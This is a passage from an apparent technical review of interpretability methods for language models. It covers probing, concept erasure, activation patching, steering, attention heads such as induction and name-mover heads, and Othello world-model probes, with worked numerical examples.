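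The damage from removing the coarse tags from earlier layers peaked around layer 3 and at layer 12, whereas probes read the tags best towards the end of the network. This is another reason to doubt the layer order that Tenney and colleagues inferred from probes. In the version without the mask, later layers also largely rebuilt the tags. When the tags were removed from one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points. The procedure removes only what a linear classifier can read, and the next layers could apparently recover the tags from what remained.

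### Causal mediation

Also in 2020, Vig and colleagues studied gender bias in language models with a method that needs no probe. Causal mediation analysis divides the effect of changing an input into the part that passes through a chosen component, the mediator, and the part that bypasses it. Let $m(x)$ be the component's value on input $x$, and let $y(x, m)$ be the output when the input is $x$ and the component has the value $m$. Then

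$$\text{total effect} = y(x', m(x')) - y(x, m(x)),$$
$$\text{indirect effect} = y(x, m(x')) - y(x, m(x)),$$
$$\text{direct effect} = y(x', m(x)) - y(x, m(x)).$$

Suppose $x$ is "The nurse said that", $x'$ is "The man said that", and $y$ measures how strongly the model prefers "he" to "she" as the next word. To find a neuron's indirect effect, the experimenter keeps $x$ as the input but gives the neuron the value it had for $x'$. This is activation patching, and later work on it regularly cites the study as a source of the method. If the total effect is 4 and the indirect effect is 3, most of the influence runs through that neuron.

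Mediation shows that a component affects the model's output but doesn't identify what information the component carries. "Nurse" and "man" differ in gender, occupation and frequency, and the neuron could be passing on any of these. A probe tests for a named property but doesn't show whether the model uses it. Intervening along a probe's direction seems to show both what is represented and whether the model uses it, and most of the later objections concern this combined method.

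### Removal takes correlated features too

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that a probe can give weight to features other than the intended one even when the intended one alone is enough for perfect accuracy. They illustrate this with a classifier that predicts a person's profession and a probe for gender. For a small numerical version, suppose the sign of each activation's first entry encodes gender, the sign of its second encodes profession, and only four activations occur.

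| Gender | Profession | Activation | After removing the probe's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| − | − | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| + | − | (3, −1) | (2, −2) |
| − | + | (−3, 1) | (−2, 2) |

The profession classifier uses only the second entry and is always right. A gender probe with weights (1, 0) would also always be right, but the nearest points would be only 1 from its boundary. With weights (1, 1) it is still always right, and every point is 1.41 from the boundary. Training that maximises the distance to the nearest points therefore chooses (1, 1), and long training with the usual logistic loss tends towards the same solution. Removing that direction sets the first two activations to zero. If gender and profession are strongly correlated, those two make up most of the data, and the profession classifier does no better than chance on them. An experimenter using amnesic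 probing would wrongly conclude that the classifier had relied on gender.

Kumar and colleagues tested this on real text by building classifiers that could not have used the concept being removed, because it never varied in their training data. One classifier judged whether two sentences contradict each other, and the concept was the presence of words such as "no" and "never". Removing it should not have changed the classifier's accuracy, but repeated projection reduced that accuracy to chance whenever the concept and the answers were correlated in the data used for the removal. For two tweet classifiers, with the author's gender and race as the concepts, accuracy fell below 60%.

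The random-direction control does not resolve this objection, because removing directions that correlate with the task will do more harm than removing random ones, whether or not the model uses the concept. Parts of speech are closely tied to the identity of the word, which BERT has to predict. The gap of 21 points between removing the coarse tags and removing random directions therefore shows that BERT's predictions depend on something correlated with parts of speech. The confusion of "and" with "rotate" suggests that information about word class was at least a large part of what they depend on.

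### Why a good reading direction need not carry the concept

Even without correlated concepts, the direction that best reads a concept can differ from the direction in which the concept changes the activations. Haufe and colleagues made this point about recordings of brain activity in 2014, and two numbers are enough to derive it. Let $s$ be the concept, +1 or −1 with equal chance, and let $n$ be independent noise with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$. The activation is

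$$h_1 = s + n, \qquad h_2 = n.$$

The best linear probe is $h_1 - h_2$, which equals $s$ exactly. Least squares gives the same answer, since the optimal weights are the inverse covariance matrix of the activations times their covariance with $s$:

$$w = \begin{pmatrix} 1+\sigma^2 & \sigma^2 \\ \sigma^2 & \sigma^2 \end{pmatrix}^{-1} \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

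The second entry contains nothing about $s$ and is useful only for cancelling the noise, yet it gets as large a weight as the first. When $s$ changes, the activation moves along (1, 0).

Interventions along the probe's direction can then miss a concept the model uses or falsely suggest that it uses one. Suppose the model's output is $h_1 + h_2 = s + 2n$. The output depends on $s$, but steering with $\alpha(1, -1)$ raises one entry and lowers the other by the same amount, so the output does not change. If the output is instead $h_2$, it does not depend on $s$, but the same steering vector changes it by $-\alpha$, and the experimenter would report that the model uses the concept.

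Removing $s$ also goes wrong. Projecting out (1, −1) turns the activation into $(n + s/2,\ n + s/2)$, from which a new probe can still partly read $s$. A second round removes (1, 1) and leaves nothing, so $n$ is destroyed along with $s$.

### Exact linear erasure

Belrose and colleagues offered a way out in *LEACE* (2023), a formula that erases a concept in a single step. It uses two different directions, one for reading the concept and one for subtracting it. For a yes-or-no concept $z$, let $\mu$ be the average activation, $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of the activations, $c$ their covariance with $z$, and $w = \Sigma^{-1}c$ the best linear probe. The general formula then reduces to

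$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot (h - \mu)}{w \cdot c}\; c.$$

In the example, $w = (1, -1)$ and $c = (1, 0)$, so the formula subtracts $h_1 - h_2 = s$ from the first entry only. This removes the concept and leaves the noise unchanged, giving $(n, n)$.

After the edit, the activations have zero covariance with the concept, so the concept's two groups have the same average activation. As with the regression of Sahoo and colleagues, no linear probe can then achieve a lower loss than a constant guess. According to *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026), the formula also guarantees the smallest average change to the activations of any edit of this form that achieves this result. For a yes-or-no concept, it removes at most one direction once the activations are rescaled. By the same reasoning, 12 part-of-speech tags need at most 11 directions, whereas Elazar's group had removed 240.

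Exact erasure also does less harm to correlated features than repeated projection does. If the first two rows of the gender table make up 80% of the data, the second entries become 0.4, −0.4, −1.6 and 1.6, and the profession classifier still gets every case right. But the entries have changed, from 1 to 0.4 in the first row, so a model that relied on their size would behave differently even if it had never used gender. A drop in performance after exact erasure is therefore better evidence of use than a drop after repeated projection, but it isn't proof.

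Non-linear information about the concept can survive despite the guarantee. Some linear information can also survive, because equal averages over all the data do not imply equal averages within each class of another task. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* adds that a linear score can still rank examples from the two groups better than chance, even though no linear probe achieves a lower average loss.

### Completeness against selectivity

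Elazar and colleagues had already described an ideal intervention as one that changes everything in the activation that represents the property (completeness) and nothing else (selectivity). This selectivity is unrelated to the measure of the same name that Hewitt and Liang defined with random labels. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) explains why the two aims conflict. A more powerful edit can remove more of the property, but it may also do more "collateral damage", and then it is impossible to tell whether the removal or the damage changed the model's behaviour.

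Canby and colleagues turned both aims into scores in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024). They measure completeness and selectivity with additional probes and combine them in a harmonic mean, which they call reliability:

$$\text{Rel} = \frac{2 \cdot \text{Comp} \cdot \text{Sel}}{\text{Comp} + \text{Sel}}.$$

An edit that does nothing is perfectly selective but has a completeness of 0, so its reliability is 0. To measure selectivity, *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) compares a probe's probabilities for another property before and after the edit, divides the shift by the largest possible shift, and subtracts the result from 1. If a probe for tense moves from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.6, 0.4), the shift is 0.3 out of a possible 0.9, so selectivity is 0.67. With a completeness of 0.9, reliability would be 0.77. The paper tests a new way of editing activations on Llama-3-8B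 and Pythia-70M. The new method reaches full completeness, and higher reliability than three older methods on all but one set of sentences.

These scores let researchers compare interventions, but they depend on probes. An edit that removes only a feature correlated with the target property will score as complete if the probe used to check it also relied on that feature. Damage to a property that nobody probed does not lower the selectivity score.

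### Patching a dormant direction

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, found a way for an intervention to succeed for the wrong reason. Their smallest example is a network that copies its input $x$ to its output through three hidden units:

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x.$$

The first unit stores the input but has no connection to the output. The second could change the output but is always 0, so it is dormant. Only the third carries the input to the output. Suppose we run the network on 1 and patch it from a run on 5, along the direction (1, 1, 0) only. The two runs differ by 4 in the first unit and by 0 in the second, and the patch spreads this difference evenly over both. The hidden state becomes (3, 2, 1) and the output is $2 \cdot 2 + 1 = 5$, as if the patch had overwritten the stored input, even though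 it did not change the third unit. Makelov and colleagues note that the roles in this toy case depend on the choice of axes, since rotating the hidden layer would exchange them. In a real model the parts belong to different components, so their roles cannot be exchanged this way.

Their real case is GPT-2 Small completing sentences that mention two people and then repeat one of the names, such as "After Anna and Tom had lunch, Tom handed the bill to", where the right answer is "Anna". Earlier work had shown that heads in layers 7 and 8 signal the position of the repeated name and that later heads use this signal to pick the other name, but it had found no significant role for the MLP in layer 8. Makelov and colleagues used an optimiser to search for the single direction whose patching best reversed the position signal, once in that MLP and once in the residual stream. The table shows how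 much of the model's preference for the right name each patch removed. A value above 100% means that the model favoured the wrong name on average.

| What they patched | Preference removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| The direction found in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

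A single direction in the MLP seemed to carry about half of the signal, though replacing the entire layer had no such effect. The MLP's 3,072 hidden numbers reach the residual stream through a matrix with 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation space cannot affect anything. As in the toy network, the optimiser had combined one of these disconnected directions, along which the two prompts' activations differed, with a dormant direction that could affect the output.

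A probe's weight vector can easily be such a mixture, because training rewards any correlation with the label, whether or not it comes from the connected part. Makelov and colleagues suggest checking for this by splitting the direction, discarding the disconnected part and patching again. When they did this in the MLP, the effect of patching shrank by more than two thirds.

### Rhymes that most models store and do not use

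Recent studies have applied both probing and patching to much larger generative models. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested whether a model has settled on a rhyme by the line break, about eight tokens before the rhyming word. They gave 14 models with up to 70 billion parameters the first line of a couplet, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright," and let them write the second.

In the largest models of all three families, linear probes at the line break predicted the upcoming rhyme word far better than probes on the first token of the new line. In Gemma-3, this gap grew from 0.11 with 1 billion parameters to 0.38 with 27 billion. But in ordinary text, probes predicted eight tokens ahead no better than word frequencies did.

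For the causal test, Ma and Rui ran the same line with a different ending ("fear" instead of "fright") and patched its activations into the original run, at either the rhyme word or the line break. The table shows how often the second line rhymed with the new ending when they patched all layers at once.

| Model | Patched at the rhyme word | Patched at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
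| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3-27B used the information stored at the line break. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, patching the rhyme word changed the rhyme even in late layers, when the line break already held information about the old rhyme. These two models used the patched word instead of the information at the line break, although a probe could read the rhyme there. Ma and Rui suspect that the line break simply collects the information by attending to the rhyme word.

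In Gemma-3-27B, the influence moves from the rhyme word to the line break around layer 30. Patching the line break in a single layer redirected at most 63% of the rhymes. To find the heads responsible, Ma and Rui ranked them by the attention weight from the line break to the rhyme word. No single head had a measurable effect, but the top five together redirected 57% of the rhymes, while random sets of heads redirected none. The attention weights were useful for choosing where to intervene, and the evidence came from the intervention. All the patching results come from five pairs of prompts, and the 95% interval for the 63% figure is 48% to 78%.

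### Was the edit large enough?

A null result from steering is harder to interpret. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) studied six Pythia models, ranging from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, using public snapshots from throughout their training. At every size, linear probes could identify the right answer almost perfectly by training step 1,000. Xun then added the probe's direction to the activations. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and snapshot, this affected the answer no more than random directions did. Chance alone would produce about two exceptions at the threshold used, and in four of the five observed, the probe's direction pushed the model away from the right answer. Xun concludes that representations become readable long before they become causal.

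Steering and random edits both had tiny effects. Xun scored each answer by the gap between its log-odds score and the best alternative's, and steering at strength 1 never changed this gap by more than 0.016. In the two largest models (not three, as stated in a caption), random edits of the same size typically changed it more, by 0.029 and 0.033. A change of 0.033 would move a probability of 50% to 50.8%. If edits in any direction do so little, they were probably too small to test whether the model uses the steered direction. Xun reports that stronger edits had no effect either, but does not list the strengths.

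Early in training, an edit of strength 1 to the 12-billion-parameter model was about 26 times the activations' typical extent along the probe's direction. The model could hardly do the task then, so there was little behaviour to steer. By the end of training it could do the task, but the same edit was less than half the typical extent.

Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, show how much the effect of steering depends on its strength. They steered 17 models towards concepts such as Paris and set the strength as a share of the length of the whole activation, because the same absolute strength isn't comparable across models. The effect rose with strength, then fell as the edit began to garble the output. When they chose the layer and strength on one set of concepts and tested them on others, steering worked at every model size from 0.6 to 72 billion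 parameters. It raised the log-probability of the concept's words relative to those of a paired concept by 4.5 to 29.4.

Xun's models, tasks and measure were different, so the strength of the edit cannot explain the whole contrast. The direction of the edit may matter as much. Wu and colleagues steered along the average activation for sentences about the concept minus the average for neutral ones. In the example with $s$ and $n$, this difference gives (1, 0), the direction in which the concept moves the activation, while Xun's method would use (1, −1). Xun's result is good evidence that a probe's weights can make a poor steering vector, at least at low strength, but weak evidence that the models did not use what the probes read.

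### One direction, four tasks

Most of these methods take for granted some version of the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model represents each high-level concept as a direction in its activation space. In its usual form the hypothesis makes two further claims. The activation for several concepts is the sum of their directions, and the length of each contribution reflects how strongly the concept is present:

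$$h \approx a_1 d_1 + a_2 d_2 + \dots$$

If this is right, a linear probe can test for $d_1$, projection can remove it, and steering with $\alpha d_1$ should produce more of the same concept as $\alpha$ grows.

*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) gives counterexamples to both claims. Hewitt, who had helped develop the structural probe and control tasks, used gradient descent to train a single steering vector that produces four different behaviours, including writing with negative sentiment, at four different strengths. At each strength the vector steers for only one task, so changing its length changes which behaviour appears instead of how intense it is. In another experiment, two vectors each steer well for their own task, but their sum steers for a third, unrelated task.

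In the experiments above, a steering effect at one strength therefore does not establish what a direction represents, because the same direction might do something else at twice the strength. Finding no effect at a few strengths is also less informative, since the effect may appear only at others.

An optimiser searched for these vectors, so they may be nothing like the directions that models normally use. Hewitt replies that differences of averages are no more natural, and that trained vectors steer better. This is a fair defence of using trained vectors for control, but it does not show how often a model's ordinary directions behave this way. Hewitt accepts that some directions may well be linear, but objects to assuming so without testing the intervention.

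## Attention patterns in generative models, from 2021

Most of the attention studies described so far used BERT, translation models or small classifiers. From 2021, researchers turned to GPT-style generative models and began to check their interpretations of attention patterns against the models' weights and the results of interventions.

### Where a head attends and what it copies

Elhage and colleagues, who showed that where a head attends is separable from what it copies, express each half as a single matrix: the query-key matrix $W_{QK}$ and the output-value matrix $W_{OV}$. If $h_i$ is the activation of token $i$, the score behind each attention weight (before scaling) is

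$$q_i \cdot k_j = h_i^\top W_{QK}\, h_j, \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K,$$

and the vector that the head adds to the residual stream of token $i$ is

$$\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, h_j, \qquad W_{OV} = W_O W_V.$$

An attention pattern shows only the weights $\alpha_{ij}$, which depend on $W_{QK}$ but not on $W_{OV}$. If two heads in the same layer had the same $W_{QK}$ and opposite $W_{OV}$, their patterns would be identical, and one head would subtract exactly what the other added.

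Elhage and colleagues justify treating the two parts separately with a thought experiment in which they run a model once, record every attention weight, and then run it again with those weights fixed. In a transformer without MLPs, and leaving out the rescaling steps, the output scores of the second run are a linear function of the input tokens, so the heads' contributions add up.

Elhage and colleagues read the behaviour of one-layer models without MLPs directly from the weights. In such a model, a head can attend from "in" back to "keep" and raise the probability of "mind", as in "keep it in mind". The same head may help with "keep them at bay". But its effect on the next word depends only on the token it attends to, so a head that raises both "mind" and "bay" after "keep" also makes "keep it in bay" more likely. They often found mistakes of this kind. The attention pattern would show a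 strong link from "in" to "keep", which is correct, but would not reveal the error.

### Induction heads

The best case for reading attention patterns is the induction head, which Elhage and colleagues found in two-layer models. It repeats what followed earlier in the text. If a text contains "Mrs Dursley" and later "Mrs", the head attends from the second "Mrs" to "Dursley" and raises the probability that "Dursley" comes next.

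This takes two heads in different layers. A head computes its score from only two activations, and in the first layer the activation at "Dursley" contains nothing about the word before it. The steps are as follows:

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from "Dursley" to "Mrs" and writes into the activation at "Dursley" that "Mrs" came before it.
2. In a later layer, the induction head's query at the second "Mrs" matches keys that carry this information, so the weight goes to "Dursley".
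3. The induction head's output-value matrix copies "Dursley" into the prediction.

The induction head's own pattern shows which earlier token the model is about to repeat. The previous-token head's pattern is misleading, because it shows each token attending to the one before it but not that a later head depends on the result. Elhage and colleagues add that gradients can miss this connection too. When an induction head puts nearly all its weight on one token, small changes in the key barely change the softmax output, so a gradient method assigns little importance to the token that made the match possible.

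Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, defined induction heads by their behaviour on random tokens, where knowledge of language doesn't help. Their test sequence has 25 random tokens repeated four times after a start marker. The prefix-matching score is the average attention weight a head puts on the tokens that followed earlier copies of the current token. In the sequence 7 2 9 7 2 9, a perfect induction head attends from the second 7 to the first 2, and from the second 2 to the first 9. On a plot, these weights form a diagonal stripe.

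Prefix matching measures only where a head attends, so an induction head also needs a good copying score, which measures how much its output favours the token it attends to. In a model with 13 billion parameters, one head scored 0.85 for prefix matching but only 0.20 for copying (on a scale from −1 to 1). On parallel sentences in English, French and German, it attended to the next word to be translated, and its output probably needs further processing by later layers. In models with more than 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues also found a few heads with high prefix-matching scores and negative copying scores, which means they attend like induction heads but make the expected token less likely.

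### Causal evidence in small models, correlation in large ones

Olsson and colleagues argued that induction heads might be the main mechanism of in-context learning. They defined in-context learning as a model predicting later tokens of a text better than earlier ones, which is broader than learning a task from a few examples. They measured it as the average error on the 500th token minus the average error on the 50th.

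"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" followed 34 models through training and compared their prediction error at the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. In models with at least two layers, the gap between the two errors grew from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (a unit of prediction error) in a short window between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. Induction heads formed in the same window. One-layer models, which can't form induction heads, showed no such jump. This evidence is only correlational, because the models may have learned at that point to combine heads across layers in general, which would produce induction heads and other useful mechanisms together.

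To test the link, they changed the architecture so that each key could mix in the key of the token before it:

$$k'_j = \sigma(\beta)\, k_j + (1 - \sigma(\beta))\, k_{j-1},$$

where $\sigma(\beta)$ is a learned number between 0 and 1 for each head. A single layer is then enough for an induction head. One-layer models with this change did develop in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier than usual.

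The strongest evidence came from ablations, more than 50,000 of them. Olsson and colleagues set one head's output to zero while holding the attention weights of all later heads at their original values. In small models without MLPs, almost all in-context learning appeared to come from induction heads. (Because it holds later patterns fixed, this ablation cannot detect what a previous-token head contributes to an induction head's pattern.) They had no ablations for their large models, where the number of heads and the cost of each test both grow with size. They graded their own evidence accordingly:

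| Claim about induction heads | Small models without MLPs | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

Later work extended the causal evidence to somewhat larger models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports zeroing all induction heads at once in models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. The two smaller models fell to chance at predicting artificial token sequences, and the largest did much worse but stayed above chance. Zeroing the same number of other heads, chosen at random, did little or no harm. Models can learn such sequences only from the context, so the results are strong evidence that in-context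 learning on this task depends on induction heads, but they don't establish how much of in-context learning on ordinary text does.

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) used a minimal task and a modified transformer to study why induction heads form when they do, in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*. They proved that training in this setup stays within a 19-dimensional part of the space of possible weights, and found that three of these dimensions account for the appearance of an induction head. The time an induction head takes to form grows with the square of the context length.

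### Why the first token takes so much weight

When the current token has not appeared earlier in the text, an induction head attends to the first token and does almost nothing. Elhage and colleagues describe the first token as a resting position with a small value vector, much like the separator token in BERT. Xiao and colleagues named such tokens "attention sinks" in a 2023 paper.

Softmax makes a head's attention weights sum to 1, so the head cannot put zero weight on every token, even when none is relevant. It is therefore useful to have a token that can receive the unneeded weight. In a generative model, the first token is a convenient choice because it is the only one that every position can attend to.

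Suppose a head scores 100 tokens, giving the first token a score of 5 and all the others 0. The first token's weight is

$$\frac{e^5}{e^5 + 99} = \frac{148.4}{247.4} = 0.60.$$

When most of the weight is on the first token and that token's value vector is close to zero, the head adds very little to the residual stream. If another token matches the query and scores 8, it gets 92% of the weight and the first token's share drops to 5%. A large weight on the first token therefore means the head is idle at the query's position.

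Averaging attention weights over heads hides which tokens the heads copy from. Suppose nine of ten heads put a weight of 0.9 on the first token, and the tenth puts 0.95 on a name that decides the next word. The averaged heatmap then shows at least 0.81 for the first token and only about 0.1 for the name, even though the name is the only token from which any head has copied much.

Averages over positions have a similar problem, as Dangal and Shakya (2026) show in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*. They measured how much weight tokens put on the token a fixed distance back, averaging over all layers and heads and over 30 random positions per text. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, the average fell from 0.0110 at a distance of 5 tokens to 0.0014 at 95 tokens. At exactly 100 tokens it jumped to about 0.040, because for some of the sampled positions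 the token 100 back was the first token, which receives a large weight. Two such positions out of 30 would be enough. If they gave the first token a weight of 0.6 and the other 28 positions gave a weight of 0.001, the average would be 0.041. Dangal and Shakya excluded this distance from their analysis, but a reader who saw only the average might conclude that the model attends especially strongly to words 100 tokens back.

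### Heads that take over when others are removed

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, combined attention patterns with interventions to explain how GPT-2 small does the name-completion task that Makelov and colleagues later used, for example completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The model gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3% of such sentences. They traced most of this to 26 heads, whose main groups work in sequence:

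1. At the second "John", some heads attend to the first "John" and signal that the name is a repeat.
2. Other heads carry this signal to the last token, where it changes the queries of a third group so that they attend less to "John".
3. This third group, the name movers, then attends mainly to "Mary" and copies the name into the prediction.

They found the name movers through an intervention called path patching, which replaces what one head sends directly to the output with what it would have sent for a sentence with three unrelated names, while the other attention heads keep their original outputs. Only a few heads had a large effect. Their attention patterns then suggested what they do, since their average weight on the right name was 0.59.

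An attention pattern cannot show that a head copies the token it attends to, so Wang and colleagues tested this separately. They passed the activations of names through each head's output-value matrix and checked whether the name was among the five highest-scoring tokens in the result. Each of the three name movers passed this test for over 95% of names, compared with under 20% for an average head. Two other heads also attended to the names, so an attention map would shade "Mary" for them too, but their output lowered the probability of the name they attended to. With the sign of their output reversed, they passed the copying test for 98% of names.

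When Wang and colleagues ablated the name movers, they found that some heads that normally don't copy the name to the output began to do so, which they named backup name movers. Because such heads can compensate for the loss, finding no effect from ablating one head does not prove that the head had no role.

Experimenters can check for this compensation by removing several candidate heads together, or by measuring a head's direct effect with path patching, which prevents later heads from compensating. Even with these checks, any list of heads may be incomplete. The 26 heads that Wang and colleagues identified failed the hardest of the study's tests for missing components, and the study left the role of the MLPs largely unexamined.

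### Moving attention without changing the text

If attention weights on certain tokens matter, then increasing those weights should change what the model does. Dangal and Shakya tried this with function tokens, meaning articles, prepositions and punctuation marks, which some researchers believe help a model to retain information from earlier in a sentence. They added a constant $\delta$ to the score of every function token, in every head and layer, before the softmax:

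$$\alpha'_{ij} \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}} + \delta\, f_j\right),$$

where $f_j$ is 1 for function tokens and 0 for others. At $\delta = 2$, the average weight on function tokens rose by 16% in OPT-1.3B and by 24% in LLaMA-3.2-1B. They report no significant benefit in GPT-2 or LLaMA-3.2-1B. In OPT-1.3B, small gains at short distances came with small losses at longer ones. LLaMA-3.2-3B got worse, though they ran it with only two random seeds. They conclude that average attention describes a model's processing but does not drive it, and that function tokens matter for what their activations contain.

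The experiment is too weak to support this conclusion. Dangal and Shakya confirmed the shift in attention only for tokens five places back, while most of the null results concern longer distances. They also report the outcomes as percentage points of "degradation", and their only formula for degradation compares attention weights at different distances. If they used that formula, they measured the effect of the change on attention rather than on the model's predictions.

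In a separate test, they measured the model's behaviour without changing its attention. Each text contained four facts about people with invented names, and they checked whether the model ranked the right name above the other three. Random guessing would succeed about 25% of the time.

| Model | Drop in average attention from 5 to 80 tokens | Right name ranked first at 80 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 10.0% |
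| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 90% | 58.5% |
| OPT-1.3B | 82% | 84.0% |

OPT's attention fades less than LLaMA's and OPT retrieves more names, which is what fading attention would predict, although Dangal and Shakya write that it is the opposite. Three models are too few to establish a link, however, and GPT-2 is about a tenth the size of the others. Comparing distances within a model gives better evidence for their view. As the distance grew from 10 to 80 tokens, average attention fell steeply, yet retrieval improved from 35.5% to 58.5% in LLaMA and from 36% to 84% in OPT. But moving the fact further away also changed the spacing between the facts, which could have made the right one easier to pick out.

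### Sorting millions of patterns automatically

Researchers have usually picked out interesting patterns by eye or with hand-written rules. In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) automated this step for StarCoder2, a family of models that write code. They treated each attention pattern as an image and trained a vision model to fill in hidden patches. Attention sinks were a problem here too, since a few tokens held most of the weight. The vision model learned to reconstruct the patterns properly only after the researchers took logarithms of the weights.

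They then collected patterns from ten kinds of completion in Java files, such as predicting a number, an operator or the end of a line, and grouped each head's patterns into clusters. A classifier received only the cluster for each head and predicted whether StarCoder2's next token was correct. StarCoder2 was correct in half of the examples, so guessing would score 50%. The classifier scored between 55% and about 70%, depending on the task, and did best on line endings in the largest model.

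The patterns thus carry some information about whether the model is right. Katzy and colleagues tested whether the heads behind them affect its predictions by zeroing the heads that most influenced the classifier. They used 1,000 examples that the model had got right and 1,000 that it had got wrong. The best result was a net gain of 271 correct predictions, or 13.6 percentage points, again for line endings in the largest model.

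This figure depends on the even split between right and wrong examples. Suppose the edit corrected 371 of the wrong predictions and spoiled 100 of the right ones, for the same net gain. On ordinary code, where the model is right 90% of the time, the edit would correct about 37 predictions in every 1,000 and spoil 90, so accuracy would fall by about 5 points.

It is also unclear why zeroing a few heads helped whether the classifier had associated their patterns with correct predictions or with wrong ones. Zeroing hundreds of either kind made every correct prediction wrong, whereas zeroing random heads reduced accuracy only gradually. The patterns therefore helped the researchers locate heads that matter, but not determine what those heads contribute. Katzy and colleagues suggest that several mechanisms compete within the model and that removing a few heads settles the competition, but they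 did not test this. They describe their method as a way to find patterns, not explanations, and recommend it for choosing which heads to study more closely.

### Testing a hypothesis that comes from a pattern

A pattern often suggests that one head depends on another, as with previous-token heads and induction heads. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, check such ideas using only the weights. The output matrix of one head can write to certain directions of the residual stream, and the query, key or value matrix of a later head can read from certain directions. If $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_m$ are the angles between these two sets of directions, their measure of overlap is

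$$\text{PK} = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \cos^2\theta_i,$$

which runs from 0 for no overlap to $m$ for complete overlap. In GPT-2 small, where $m$ is 64, the highest scores included links from previous-token heads to the keys of induction heads. They also included a link to the queries of one of Wang and colleagues' name movers, from a head in the group that makes them attend less to the repeated name. Such an overlap shows that one head is well placed to use what another writes, but whether it does so on a given text still requires an intervention.

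Another test is to write down the rule that a pattern seems to follow and make the head obey it. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, did this for two-layer models without MLPs, and Adam Scherlis describes the results in a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper. The researchers replaced a head's attention pattern with an idealised one and left its output-value matrix alone. They then compared the model's error with the error after ablating the head:

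$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{ablated}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{idealised}}}{\mathcal{L}_{\text{ablated}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{original}}}.$$

For the previous-token head, the rule "always attend to the token before" recovered 99% of the head's contribution, so it describes nearly everything about the attention pattern that matters to the model's predictions. For the induction head, the rule "attend to whatever followed the last copy of this token, and otherwise to the first token" recovered about 65%. Extending the rule to matches of two tokens in a row added another 10 points. About a quarter of the induction head's contribution therefore depends on details of its attention pattern that neither rule captures.

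## Probing for world states and truth, from 2022

From 2022, researchers increasingly probed for what a text describes, such as the position in a board game, the location of a city or whether a statement is true, rather than for properties of the text itself, such as parts of speech or parse trees. They wanted to know whether models trained only to predict text learn only word statistics or also something about the world that produced the text.

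### A board game learned from lists of moves

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small GPT-type model on games of Othello, in which two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. The model received each game as a list of the squares played, with no information about the board, the colours or the rules.

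After the model was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data, which excluded about a quarter of all possible games. The error rate was still only 0.02%.

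They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20.4% of the squares wrong, not much better than the 26.7% for an untrained model. Probes with one hidden layer got only 1.7% wrong at the best layer, while the same kind of probe got at least 25.4% wrong on the untrained model. The probe therefore could not have worked out the board by itself from a random mix of the moves. Li and colleagues concluded that the model stores the board in a non-linear form.

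To test whether the model uses this information, they edited the activations with the gradient of the probe's error, much as Giulianelli's group had done with an LSTM:

1. Choose a square and a new state for it, for example changing E6 from white to black.
2. From the fourth layer on, move the last token's activation until the probe reads the altered board.
3. Repeat this at every later layer, because those layers also draw on unedited activations and may restore the old disc.
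4. If the altered board has N legal moves, take the model's N most probable moves and count the wrong inclusions and omissions.

Judged against the altered board, the edited model made an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the edit. On 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, the edit reduced the errors from 2.59 to 0.06. This is unusually strong evidence that the model uses its representation of the board to predict moves. An edit that merely damaged the model would be very unlikely to produce the right set of legal moves, and the model can't have memorised moves for the unreachable boards.

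### The same board with different labels

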